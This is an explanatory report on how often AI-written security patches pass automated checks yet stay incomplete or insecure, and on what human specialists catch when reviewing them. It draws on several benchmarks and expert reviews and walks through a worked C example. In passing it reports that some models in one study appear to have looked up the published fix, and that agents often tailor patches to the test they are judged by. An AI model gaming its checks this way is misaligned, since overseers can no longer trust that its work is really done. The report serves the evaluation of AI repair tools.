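# Can security specialists spot incomplete or insecure AI vulnerability fixes?

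## What makes a vulnerability fix incomplete or insecure?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owners never intended, such as running the attacker's code or handing over private data. A vulnerability fix, or security patch, is a change meant to remove the flaw. Large language models now write such fixes, usually through agents, which are programs that let a model read and edit a code repository, run tests, and use the results to revise its fix until it passes.

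A fix can stop the known attack but leave the program open to a slightly different one, and a person often makes the final decision on whether to accept it. Programmers wrote incomplete fixes long before language models did. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cite a count in which about 7% of security patches did not fully fix their target and another 5% introduced a new vulnerability. The difference now is the volume of patches. In 1Password's test of AI-written patches, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic comments that patch generation has outpaced patch verification.

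### What a fix has to do

Li and colleagues say an effective security fix must remove the given vulnerability, introduce no new bug or vulnerability, and preserve the program's existing behavior. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that repair C and C++ code, defines these conditions precisely enough to test. For any input that triggers the flaw in the old program, the patched program must either reject the input or handle it safely. For any input that a correctly repaired program accepts, the patched program must produce equivalent output and no new memory error.

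A proof of concept is an input or small program that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it. It follows one exploit path, meaning one route by which an attacker's input reaches the flawed code, and there may be several. *PoCo* (2025), a paper on generating exploits for smart contracts, notes that a correct patch must block every path, not just the one an exploit needs.

A program may also crash far from the root cause, the defect that makes the attack possible. Shen and colleagues describe a case in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler must bundle the arguments of a call into an array once there are 15 of them. A wrong constant made the compiler skip this step in certain calls. The virtual machine that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as a pointer to the array and read memory out of bounds. The crash report showed only the failure in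 the virtual machine, so an AI agent added a type check there, in the routine behind one string method. This stopped the crash, but the compiler still produced malformed code, and the same fault remained reachable through a similar method for arrays. If the first argument was a real array, the new check let it through and the string method silently worked on the wrong arguments.

### Why passing the automated checks is not enough

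Repair systems check candidate patches in much the same way. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech applied each patch, compiled the program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the input that had caused the crash. If any step failed, the agent got the error output and could try again, up to three attempts in all. A patch that passes every check is a test-passing fix, which many papers call "plausible". *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one such repair system, warns that a plausible patch may only suppress the symptom, for example by removing a critical function.

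Compiling shows only that the code is well formed. The existing tests cover what the developers thought to test, mostly ordinary features, and may never run the vulnerable lines. Replaying the proof of concept tests the vulnerability directly, but it covers only one path. It also has a subtler weakness that Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, call oracle reuse, in which the agent builds its patch to stop a particular input and the system then judges the patch by whether it stops that same input. Passing is much weaker evidence of a sound fix than it would be if the agent had never seen the test.

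The testing setup can fail too. A program that does not start will not crash on the attack input, so Iranmanesh and colleagues record "inconclusive" as a separate outcome from "blocked". *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a case from early repair research in which the PHP test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests.

Sanitizers and fuzzing make the checks stricter. A sanitizer is extra code that the compiler inserts to catch errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for C, reports reads and writes outside the memory that a program has reserved. It can catch errors only on inputs that somebody runs, and many flaws, such as a missing permission check, corrupt no memory. Fuzzing supplies more inputs by automatically generating and mutating them, and watches for crashes. The number of crashing inputs it finds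 can depend heavily on the fuzzer. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable program in two ways, for ten minutes each. A fuzzer that started from the proof of concept and stayed near its path found a median of 33 additional crashing inputs per vulnerability, while a general one found 4.

Fuzzing can miss incomplete fixes even when it runs for a long time. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) fuzzed for 12 hours per bug, but their human raters still found that some of the fixes that passed left the root cause in place. Fuzzing also needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to a chosen part of the code, and it cannot find flaws in code the harness does not reach.

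Some benchmarks compare behaviour as well. Meta (2025) added differential testing to its AutoPatchBench, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences. Shen and colleagues compare outputs with those of a program they had repaired by hand. This catches fixes that break legitimate features, but it requires a correct fix to compare against, which a reviewer of a patch for a newly found flaw does not have.

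### One flaw, four fixes

A short C function makes the ways of failing concrete. It stores a user's name in a 16-byte block of memory.

```c
struct user { char *name; };

int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char *buf = malloc(16);
    if (buf == NULL)
        return -1;
    memcpy(buf, src, len);   /* copy len bytes */
    buf[len] = '\0';         /* add the terminator */
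    free(u->name);           /* release the old name */
    u->name = buf;
    return 0;
}
```

C does not stop `memcpy` from writing past the end of the block. A 15-byte name fits with its terminator, the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. For a 40-byte name, `memcpy` writes 41 bytes, 25 of them over whatever lies next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take control of the program. Two functions call `set_name`: `signup()`, which takes the name for a new account from a web form, and `import_profile()`, which reads a name from an uploaded file and can replace the name on an existing account. The proof of concept sends 40 bytes through the sign-up form, and the project's tests use ordinary short names.

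Suppose an agent changes `malloc(16)` to `malloc(64)`. Forty bytes now fit and the crash is gone. This is a symptom fix, which stops the visible failure but leaves the root cause, here a copy with no limit on its length. A 64-byte name still overflows the new block by one byte because of its terminator. A reviewer needs little special knowledge to catch this, but must ask what limits `len` and remember to count the terminator. Team Atlanta's reviewers found cases in which an agent had enlarged a buffer without fixing the off-by-one miscalculation that caused the overflow.

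Suppose instead that the agent leaves `set_name` as it was and adds a check to one caller:

```c
/* in signup() */
if (len > 15)
    return -1;
```

Sign-up is now safe, but an uploaded profile with a long name still overflows the buffer. An incomplete fix of this sort closes at least one exploit path but leaves at least one other open. It is hard to review because the diff, the listing of changed lines, shows only a sound check in a sensible place. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to search the program for other calls to `set_name`.

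Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel, all written by human developers. They found three common causes: overlooking the same flaw elsewhere in the code, being misled by the crash, and introducing a new error in the fix. In one case, developers corrected a flaw in several filesystems but missed it in another, tmpfs. The tmpfs flaw later received its own entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

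A fix can also be incomplete because the check it adds is flawed. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry with a name such as `../escape.txt` could land outside the target directory, so in 2016 the project added a check that each entry's full path starts with the target's path. The check compared characters rather than directory names, so if the target was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` would pass. The project fixed this more than nine years later. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to know or test how string comparison treats file paths; searching for other callers would not have revealed it.

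Now let the agent put its check in the right function but handle the error badly:

```c
/* at the top of set_name() */
if (len > 15) {
    free(u->name);
    return -1;
}
```

No input can overflow the buffer any more, but the error branch frees the memory that holds the old name and leaves `u->name` pointing to it. The fix therefore adds a use-after-free, in which the program keeps using memory it has already freed and whose contents an attacker may by then control. The proof of concept cannot reveal this flaw because it uses a new account, which has no old name to free. Triggering it takes an existing account, a profile import with an overlong name, and then any page that displays the name. To find it, a reviewer has to check what still points to the freed memory after the function fails. People who work on memory safety do this by habit, but others can easily skip it.

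OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a vulnerability patch with this kind of mistake on 22 September 2016. The patch moved a message buffer in memory but left a pointer to the old location. OpenSSL (2016) rated the new vulnerability Critical and published a correction within days, without its usual advance notice.

The correct fix drops one line:

```c
/* at the top of set_name() */
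if (len > 15)
    return -1;
```

Every caller now passes through the check, and a rejected name leaves the record unchanged. The check is identical to the one that failed in `signup()`, but it is in a different place. A reviewer still needs to confirm that the callers handle a return value of -1. They should, since the original function could already return it when memory ran out. The reviewer also needs to confirm that the product's intended limit is 15 characters, which the code alone can't show. If the product is supposed to accept longer names, this fix wrongly rejects legitimate users, and the right fix is to allocate enough memory for the actual length.

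The following table assumes that the fuzzing harness sends names through the sign-up form, one new account at a time.

| Change | Compiling, existing tests, replay with AddressSanitizer | Fuzzing the sign-up form | What exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer enlarged to 64 bytes | Passes | Fails once an input reaches 64 bytes | Any name of 64 bytes or more |
| Length check in `signup()` only | Passes | Passes | An overlong name in an imported profile |
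| Check that frees the old name | Passes | Passes | An overlong import to an existing account, then any use of the name |
| Length check in `set_name()` | Passes | Passes | Nothing |

A different harness that called `set_name` directly would expose the unguarded copy left by the fix that changed only one caller. It would still miss the use-after-free if it used a fresh record each time.

Some fixes are hard to classify this way. 1Password's researchers describe patches for Spring AI, a Java framework in which user input could reach an evaluator that can execute code. The models often escaped selected characters in the input instead of replacing the evaluator with a restricted one, which would have been a correct fix. Escaping is fragile because it blocks the known attack inputs but leaves the dangerous operation in place. Whether such a fix counts as wrong depends on whether anyone finds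 an input that gets through.

### Misses, false alarms and the verdict behind them

A reviewer can miss a wrong fix by accepting it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. How much each error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of wrong fixes among those the reviewer sees.

In a hypothetical set of 20 test-passing fixes, 5 are wrong, a base rate of 25%. A reviewer rejects 3 of the 5 wrong fixes and 3 of the 15 correct ones, which makes 2 misses (40% of the wrong fixes) and 3 false alarms (20% of the correct ones). The reviewer has judged 15 of the 20 correctly, but so would someone who accepted everything without looking, so overall accuracy is of little use on its own. The review cuts the share of wrong fixes among those accepted from 25% to 2 in 14, or about 14%, but also sends back three good ones. If 10 of the 20 fixes were wrong and the error rates stayed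 the same, 4 of the 12 accepted fixes would be wrong, or a third.

Scoring reviewers or tools requires knowing which fixes are wrong. The verdict on each fix that a study treats as correct is called the ground truth. Even the official patch from the project's developers, the obvious standard, can be wrong. The 2016 check in plexus-utils would have counted as correct for nine years. Shen and colleagues therefore inspected the official patches by hand, discarded tasks whose patch had missed the root cause, and removed unrelated changes from the rest. Iranmanesh and colleagues score patches with separate exploits that the repairing agent never sees. Wang and colleagues use the official patch only as a reference and take a majority vote of three raters. Reviewers can also disagree, and Team Atlanta's could not settle on a verdict for four patches, which they labelled controversial.

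A weak ground truth can penalise a reviewer for spotting a flaw that the study missed. Suppose the study behind the 20 fixes had relied on replaying the proof of concept, and one of the three "false alarms" was the 64-byte buffer. The reviewer was right to flag that fix. With the verdict corrected, there are 6 wrong fixes, of which the reviewer caught 4, and the false alarms fall to 2 in 14.

### Who counts as a security specialist

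A security specialist is a person whose job or substantial practice is finding, exploiting or fixing security flaws. A course in secure programming or long experience as a developer is not enough. The distinction affects what a reviewer can be expected to notice. Spotting the use-after-free above takes a fairly particular kind of security knowledge that a web application specialist might not have. The developer who maintains the program may well do better than an outside expert at noticing the forgotten caller, because that requires knowledge of the program.

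Few studies have recruited specialists in this sense. The "experts" in Wang and colleagues' study were eight graduate students who only just qualify, each with research experience in software security and more than a year of work on vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's members, who checked the patches themselves, are more clearly specialists. They had built one of the leading systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a United States government contest in automated vulnerability repair. Other researchers have used computer science students with an hour or two of teaching on vulnerabilities.

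In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe a planned experiment on repairing code with AI help. They piloted the design on eight PhD students with basic to intermediate Python skills and intend to hire 60 freelance developers for the main study. They deliberately chose general developers over security experts to learn how AI assistance serves people who may lack formal security training, so the results will not show what a specialist would have noticed.

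## How many AI fixes that pass the tests are still wrong?

Researchers estimate how often these fixes are wrong by running stricter checks on fixes that stop the proof of concept. In two 2026 studies, between a third and two fifths of such fixes from the strongest agents failed. The share depends on which bugs the researchers chose and what they counted as wrong. Many published figures combine fixes that leave an exploit path open with fixes that reject a few legitimate inputs, which is much less serious.

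### Tests that the maintainers wrote

When developers fix a bug in a mature project, they often add a test for it in the same commit. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), at Northwestern University, used such tests to check AI fixes in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They gathered 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They gave an agent the code from before the fix, a description of the bug, and instructions for building and testing the project. The agent did not see the proof of concept or the maintainers' test. The researchers then rebuilt the program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the existing tests, and ran the maintainers' test.

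Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, stopped the crash on 101 of 112 bugs (90.2%), but passed the maintainers' tests on only 68 (60.7%). That means 33 of the 101 fixes that stopped the crash (32.7%) failed the maintainers' tests. At most six of those 33 also failed the existing tests, since only six of all 112 fixes did. Even if all six were among the 33, more than a quarter of the fixes that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests still failed the maintainers' tests.

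That standard covers more than security. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints, and a call such as `range(9.9, [])` made it treat an array as a string and crash. The maintainers corrected the faulty check that decided which arguments were strings. A more defensive patch could throw an error whenever either argument at that point is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP deliberately accepts by converting the string to a number. This breaks a feature without helping an attacker, and a security specialist who did not know PHP's conversion rules might well approve the patch. Because the 32.7% includes failures of this kind, it probably overstates how many fixes left a security hole.

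Test-based scoring can also penalise a correct fix. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the flaw properly but also edited a test file that the maintainers had changed. The evaluation software could not apply the maintainers' version over the agent's edits and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found that such collisions could affect as many as 32% of cases in a full run, so their system restores the test files before applying the maintainers' tests.

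In the same study, an agent using the older Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 69.4% of the 62 Go bugs without seeing the proof of concept's source code, and in 95.2% when shown it. The share of fixes passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Among fixes that stopped the crash, the proportion that failed those tests therefore rose from about 40% to about 49%. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be noise, but the result fits the worry about oracle reuse.

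### Checking behaviour as well as crashes

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench because an older benchmark, SEC-bench, had become too easy to pass. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 repair tasks in C and C++. But SEC-bench replays only one proof of concept per task, and its vulnerabilities are public, so the developers' fixes may have been in the models' training data. Shen and colleagues found that 22.0% of Codex's patches were near copies of those fixes, and the average across three agents was 25%.

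The agents also tended to change code where the program crashed. Codex changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program failed, in 81% of its patches. In 92 tasks the developers had fixed the code elsewhere, but 64% of the patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and passed the tests.

PatchBench tests agents on 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies away from the crash. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit, and near copies of the original patches almost disappeared. Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed the full set of checks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 97.2% and 59.2%, which means 207 of its fixes stopped the crash but 81 of those were wrong. Of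 the 81, 33 still crashed on related inputs. The other 48 did not, but they failed a check on the program's ordinary behaviour.

These behaviour checks run the patched program on harmless inputs and look for new memory errors and for output that differs from that of a correctly repaired version. They then run the project's own tests. An average of 95.7% of patches passed the memory-error check, but only 75.5% passed the output comparison.

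To find out whether the output comparison was rejecting patches for harmless differences, Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that had failed only that check. They concluded that none of them had fixed the vulnerability. A patch by Anthropic's agent Claude Code for assimp, a library that imports 3D models, shows how a change in output can reveal a misplaced fix. A loop skipped some faces of a model without advancing its counter, which led to a buffer overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, so a reviewer who only replayed the crash would have seen nothing wrong, but the imported model now had a different number of faces.

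The table shows what share of the fixes that stopped the proof of concept were still wrong. The counts are calculated from the percentages the two groups published.

| Study and model | Stopped the proof of concept | Of those, failed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 | 38 (44%) |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 of 112 | 41 (43%) |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 of 112 | 33 (33%) |
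| Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 in OpenHands | 205 of 213 | 115 (56%) |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands | 209 of 213 | 85 (41%) |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 208 of 213 | 87 (42%) |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 207 of 213 | 81 (39%) |

Within each study, the newer models did better. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the open-source agent OpenHands reduced the share of wrong fixes by 15 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than any in the table, and these may well do better still. Raising Codex's budget limit from $5 to $25 per task made little difference, increasing the share of tasks it solved from 59.2% to 61.5%.

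The PatchBench shares probably overstate how often AI fixes are wrong in everyday work. Shen and colleagues selected tasks that defeat the obvious repair, and some of the 81 bad Codex patches failed the project's own tests, so they would never reach a reviewer in a pipeline that runs those tests. But a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place. The researchers also cite a hand inspection of patches for flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, which judged 16% to 38% of the patches that had passed all the automatic checks to be wrong.

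### Six difficult vulnerabilities

1Password's research unit studied only six vulnerabilities but made a very large number of attempts to fix each. It chose recent ones so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and each needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The six were Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gives a local user full control of the machine; a use-after-free in Chrome on macOS; and flaws that let an attacker run code through the ActiveMQ message broker, the Exim mail server, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

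OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of three environments and nine prompts. Some prompts included correct information about the cause or the remedy, and some included wrong information. Of the 6,480 attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the published fix, leaving 6,080 to analyse. They had expected a success rate above 67%.

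26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the last group.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
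| Fixed the flaw, but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one exploit path open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw, but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile, including those that escaped characters in Spring AI. Spring AI evaluates expressions in a small language that can look up values or call Java code. In simplified form, the program places the user's text between quotation marks inside a longer expression, and an attacker sends text that closes the quotation and continues with a command.

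A model given this attack in its prompt can write a patch that escapes the quotation mark, so the evaluator treats it as an ordinary character. The proof of concept then fails and ordinary queries still work, so the patch looks finished. But it is secure only if the escaping covers every dangerous character on every route.

Whether a reviewer accepts a fragile patch depends on their standard. On its *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 1Password says that 17% of the AI patches fixed the underlying vulnerability robustly, which is roughly what remains of the 26.0% after removing a third. A reviewer who required robust, clean fixes would therefore reject about five in six patches, while one who required only that a patch close the known flaw and add no new one would reject a little over half.

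#### What the prompt's guidance changed

Published figures on how guidance affects AI fixes use different measures. 1Password's current text, which reflects the study's update of 26 October 2026, reports only clean fixes. The rate was 31% when the prompt held only vetted, correct information and 15% when the information about the cause or remedy was wrong. In August, eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reported a "fix-success rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance.

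The August measure probably includes fixes that changed other behaviour. Its three rates average about 44%, which is far from 26.0% but close to 46.1%, the share of all patches that closed the flaw whether or not they changed other behaviour. The 47% overall "success rate" in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* seems to include such fixes too.

The success rate under wrong guidance is about 15% on both measures. This is odd because it would mean that almost no patch written under wrong guidance fixed the flaw while changing other behaviour, although a fifth of all patches did. One of the two figures may be mislabelled. On either measure, wrong guidance cut the success rate by at least half, which matters to a reviewer who receives a patch with an unchecked diagnosis.

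#### How far to trust the grading

The strongest criticism of the study is that the two models under test graded the patches, both their own and each other's. Their verdicts matched the researchers' manual review 65.9% of the time. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, lists this among the weaknesses that 1Password's researchers had recorded in their own August paper.

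The graders also used the official fixes as their standard, and the kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next commit. Of 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. In the Chrome case, many patches only moved the use-after-free to another function, and the graders passed many of these as clean. Both grading mistakes make the AI patches look better than they were, and the October text keeps the August figures of 26.0% and 53.9%, so the true share of clean fixes for these six vulnerabilities may be even lower.

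The 53.9% figure doesn't apply to everyday patching because the researchers chose hard cases, used misleading prompts, and counted every patch they analysed, even if a project's tests would have stopped it. They acknowledge that their default tool settings and cost limits may have made the models perform worse. CyberScoop points out that the study left out newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

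### Flaws that a fix adds

By 1Password's grading, 4.5% of patches added a vulnerability, though the missed kernel errors suggest the real share was higher. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for vulnerabilities added during ordinary bug fixing. They compared AI and human patches for the same issues using SWE-bench, which pairs GitHub issues from popular Python projects with the changes that resolved them.

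The researchers ran three static analysis tools, which search code for dangerous patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each patch. They kept only files in which at least two tools reported something new, and one researcher checked each report by hand. On 21,294 issues, Meta's Llama 3.3 added 135 confirmed vulnerabilities and the developers added 12. One issue was a request for stronger password hashing. Llama wrote a new hasher that relied on SHA-256, which is so fast to compute that attackers can guess passwords quickly, and added a check that used the even weaker MD5.

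The gap nearly disappeared for a more recent small model. On the benchmark's test set of 2,294 issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano added 3 vulnerabilities and the developers added 2, numbers too small to show a difference. Sajadi and colleagues examined the published patches of four agents on the same issues. Three of the agents added between 2 and 4 vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, which was running Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, added 44, but 35 of these came from three issues, and its diff for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

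Even Llama's 135 vulnerabilities affect only 0.6% of the issues, far below the failure rates for security fixes, but the two numbers measure different things. Sajadi and colleagues counted only newly added flaws and discarded any that only one tool flagged, so their counts are a minimum. Few of the issues concerned security, and many of the patches did not resolve the issue. The four agents succeeded on 22% to 34% of the test set, so a project's tests would have stopped many of their patches before review.

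### How often people get security fixes wrong

According to a survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues, about 12% of human-written security patches are incomplete or add a flaw. An AI failure rate of a third or more looks several times higher.

The comparison is unfair to the AI systems in at least two ways. A faulty human patch is counted only if someone later discovers the fault, which can take years, as it did in plexus-utils, while the AI patches went straight into checks designed to expose faults. The human patches had also gone through whatever review the project required, while the AI patches came directly from the model.

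People can also write faulty fixes for hard vulnerabilities. The kernel's first fix for Copy Fail is one example, and flyingpenguin describes another, in which the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, wrote a fix containing a crash that any client could trigger. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the larger benchmarks don't provide a rate either. Le and colleagues included a bug only if the developers' own fix passed every test, so the human score in their set is automatically 100%. Shen and colleagues do not say how many tasks they discarded because of a faulty official patch. None of these studies had developers and agents fix the same vulnerabilities and then ran the same hidden tests on both sets of fixes.

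## What do experts find when they inspect fixes that passed every check?

Specialists who read AI-written fixes line by line reject many that passed every automated check, between a quarter and almost half in the two largest reviews. Because the specialists' own judgments defined which fixes counted as correct, these reviews are better evidence about the fixes than about how well specialists judge them.

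### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams entered systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. The final included 63 vulnerabilities across 24 open-source projects. The organisers wrote most of them, modelling them on real past vulnerabilities.

After the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) ran two fairly ordinary coding agents on the same 63 flaws to learn which flaws a capable system should be able to fix. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that searches the code and writes patches, taken from Team Atlanta's winning system. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. For each flaw, an agent received the proof of concept, the sanitizer report and the list of functions running at the crash.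 It got three runs, with up to three patches per run. Two experts then judged the patches that passed the tests, which took about one person-week per agent.

The experts rejected 20 of 53 fixes for Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (46%). These appear to be counts of vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, because Zhang and colleagues credit Claude Code with fixing 33 of the 63 flaws across its three runs and MultiRetrieval with 31, the same numbers that remain after the rejections. If one good patch in three runs was enough for a flaw to count as fixed, the chance that a randomly chosen patch was wrong was probably higher than these percentages.

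One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, received several kinds of bad fix. The program kept using a pointer to memory it had already released, because of a fault in a memory routine that several parts of the code call. Some patches dealt with the pointer in one caller but left the routine faulty for the others. Another patch removed the call that released the memory, which made the pointer safe but caused a memory leak.

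Other patches stopped the attack but broke something else. Apache Commons Compress, a Java library, unpacks archives that may contain symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. An attacker can point such a link outside the destination folder. The library should check where each link leads without changing it, but one agent rewrote relative links as absolute paths. This blocked the attack, but the links would break if a user moved the unpacked folder. In libavif, an image library, a patch that stopped a crash gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours, because the conversion between colour formats depends on neighbouring pixels.

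Patch accuracy varied widely among the competing systems. By the contest's own scoring, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's 37 patches were correct, as were 79.2% of the 24 from the security company Trail of Bits. Shellphish, a university team, submitted only 11 patches, all of them correct. The company Theori submitted 63, of which 31.7% were correct, and the team Fuzzing Brain submitted 60, of which 23.3% were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute those low rates mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges.

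From the two stronger records, Shen and colleagues conclude that between 16% and 21% of a good system's patches are still wrong. They quote the 16% as the lower end of a hand inspection, but it appears to be Team Atlanta's contest score. The contest organisers scored each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, which is a broader test than one proof of concept but is not a hand review.

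### Ten agents and 630 patches

In 2026 Team Atlanta repeated the exercise with newer tools, pairing four coding agents with five models in ten configurations. Each configuration tried to fix each of the 63 crashes once, which produced 630 patches. Team members read all of them by hand, and a second person checked 456. The team called a patch semantically incorrect if it passed the automated checks without correctly fixing the vulnerability, including when it added a bug or changed what the program does. They found 145 such patches across 34 of the vulnerabilities.

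Team Atlanta's other figures suggest that roughly 25% to 28% of the patches that passed the automated checks were wrong. The weakest of the ten configurations correctly fixed about 36 of the 63 crashes and the best about 45, so the ten together produced between 370 and 440 correct patches. Adding the 145 wrong patches gives 515 to 585 that passed. The share of wrong patches was about 20% for the best configurations and 40% for the weakest.

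The reviewers sorted the wrong patches by cause. A patch could have more than one cause, so the entries add up to 155.

| What the reviewers found | Entries | Kind of bad fix |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Often a broken feature rather than a security hole |
| Suppressed the crash, not its cause | 38 | Symptom fix |
| Guard too weak, or a check missing | 28 | Incomplete fix |
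| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Mostly incomplete, as an attacker may still control a value the code trusts |
| Wrong protection strategy | 15 | Often fragile |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Undecided |

If each patch appears at most once under each cause, between 86 and 96 of the 145 failed to fix the vulnerability properly, or roughly 15% to 19% of all the patches that passed the checks. Most of the others broke or changed a feature. In one such case, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early, so it skipped work it should still have done.

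The list has no separate entry for patches that add a vulnerability, so it gives no rate for them.

The cases under "wrong function" and "wrong strategy" require the most specialised knowledge. Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, has a function that returns a packet's stated length, which an attacker who writes the packet can set to any number. The vulnerable code used this length to size a memory operation, and many agents' fixes still used it. Such a patch may look reasonable because it compares a length with something, so the reviewer has to know that the length came from the attacker.

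The contest included a vulnerability in how Log4j2, a Java logging library, looks up information through JNDI. JNDI is a Java interface for finding objects by name, sometimes on other machines. Many agents restricted lookups to an approved list of protocols, but the reviewers judged that the right fix was to disable lookups entirely. Someone who remembers how attackers abused JNDI in Log4j2 in 2021 would immediately be suspicious of the list.

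Team Atlanta's findings do not independently confirm those of Zhang and colleagues. Team Atlanta credits eight people with its evaluation. Seven of them also co-wrote the contest paper, and the eighth helped prepare its published materials. Fabian Fleischer checked patches by hand for both. There is no sign that the team favoured its own tool, MultiRetrieval, since the contest paper's reviewers found it wrong more often than Claude Code. But people who have worked together for years are likely to share a view of what a correct fix looks like, and both evaluations used the same 63 flaws. This overlap makes the two sets of results easier to compare over time, and the improvement between them is probably real, but an outside group might not have rejected the same patches.

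### When an expert sees only the disputed patches

Because expert time is expensive, *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models for most of the reading. AI agents write small programs with planted vulnerabilities, typically about 1,000 lines long with six attack paths. Coding agents must then find and repair the flaws without being told where they are, and hidden tests attack the repaired programs.

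Luo and colleagues selected one patch for each of 353 tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rated the completeness of each repair from 0 to 100 twice, each time without seeing its other rating. The same model had powered the agents that built the tasks. A human security expert reviewed only the 41 patches whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points, and judged 29 of them incomplete.

Luo and colleagues also report that an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The 100 were probably all the passing patches from the study's strongest agent, which ran the model GLM-5.3, because that agent passed 28.33% of the 353 tasks, or exactly 100.

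If the expert saw only the 41 disputed patches, the 8 incomplete patches among the 100 that passed must be among the 29 the expert judged incomplete. The expert found nothing incomplete in the other 12, so at most 20 of the passing patches were reviewed by a human. The remaining 80 or more count as good because two calls to one model gave similar ratings, so 8% is a minimum. At least 40% of the passing patches the expert read were incomplete, but these were the ones on which the ratings disagreed, so they were likely to be the doubtful ones.

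The 8% figure is also low partly because SecProbe's hidden tests try many attacks, so a patch that passes them has been checked more thoroughly than one that stopped a single proof of concept. For both reasons, the figure is not directly comparable to Team Atlanta's 25% to 28%.

### When the reviewers write the answer key

In their survey *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) judged patches that had passed the tests by comparing them with the human developer's fix. Their experts were co-authors of the survey, which they describe as common practice in the field. Research on ordinary bug repair has long used the same comparison. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) notes that researchers accept a patch as correct if its meaning is similar to the developer's, though nobody has defined how similar it must be.

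*APR4Vul* (Bui, Paramitha and colleagues, 2023) tested ten repair tools, all older than today's coding agents, on 79 real vulnerabilities in Java programs. Three of the paper's authors reviewed each patch by hand, judging separately whether it removed the vulnerability and whether the program still did everything it should. Of the patches that passed all the tests, about 73% removed the vulnerability, but only 44% did so without breaking anything.

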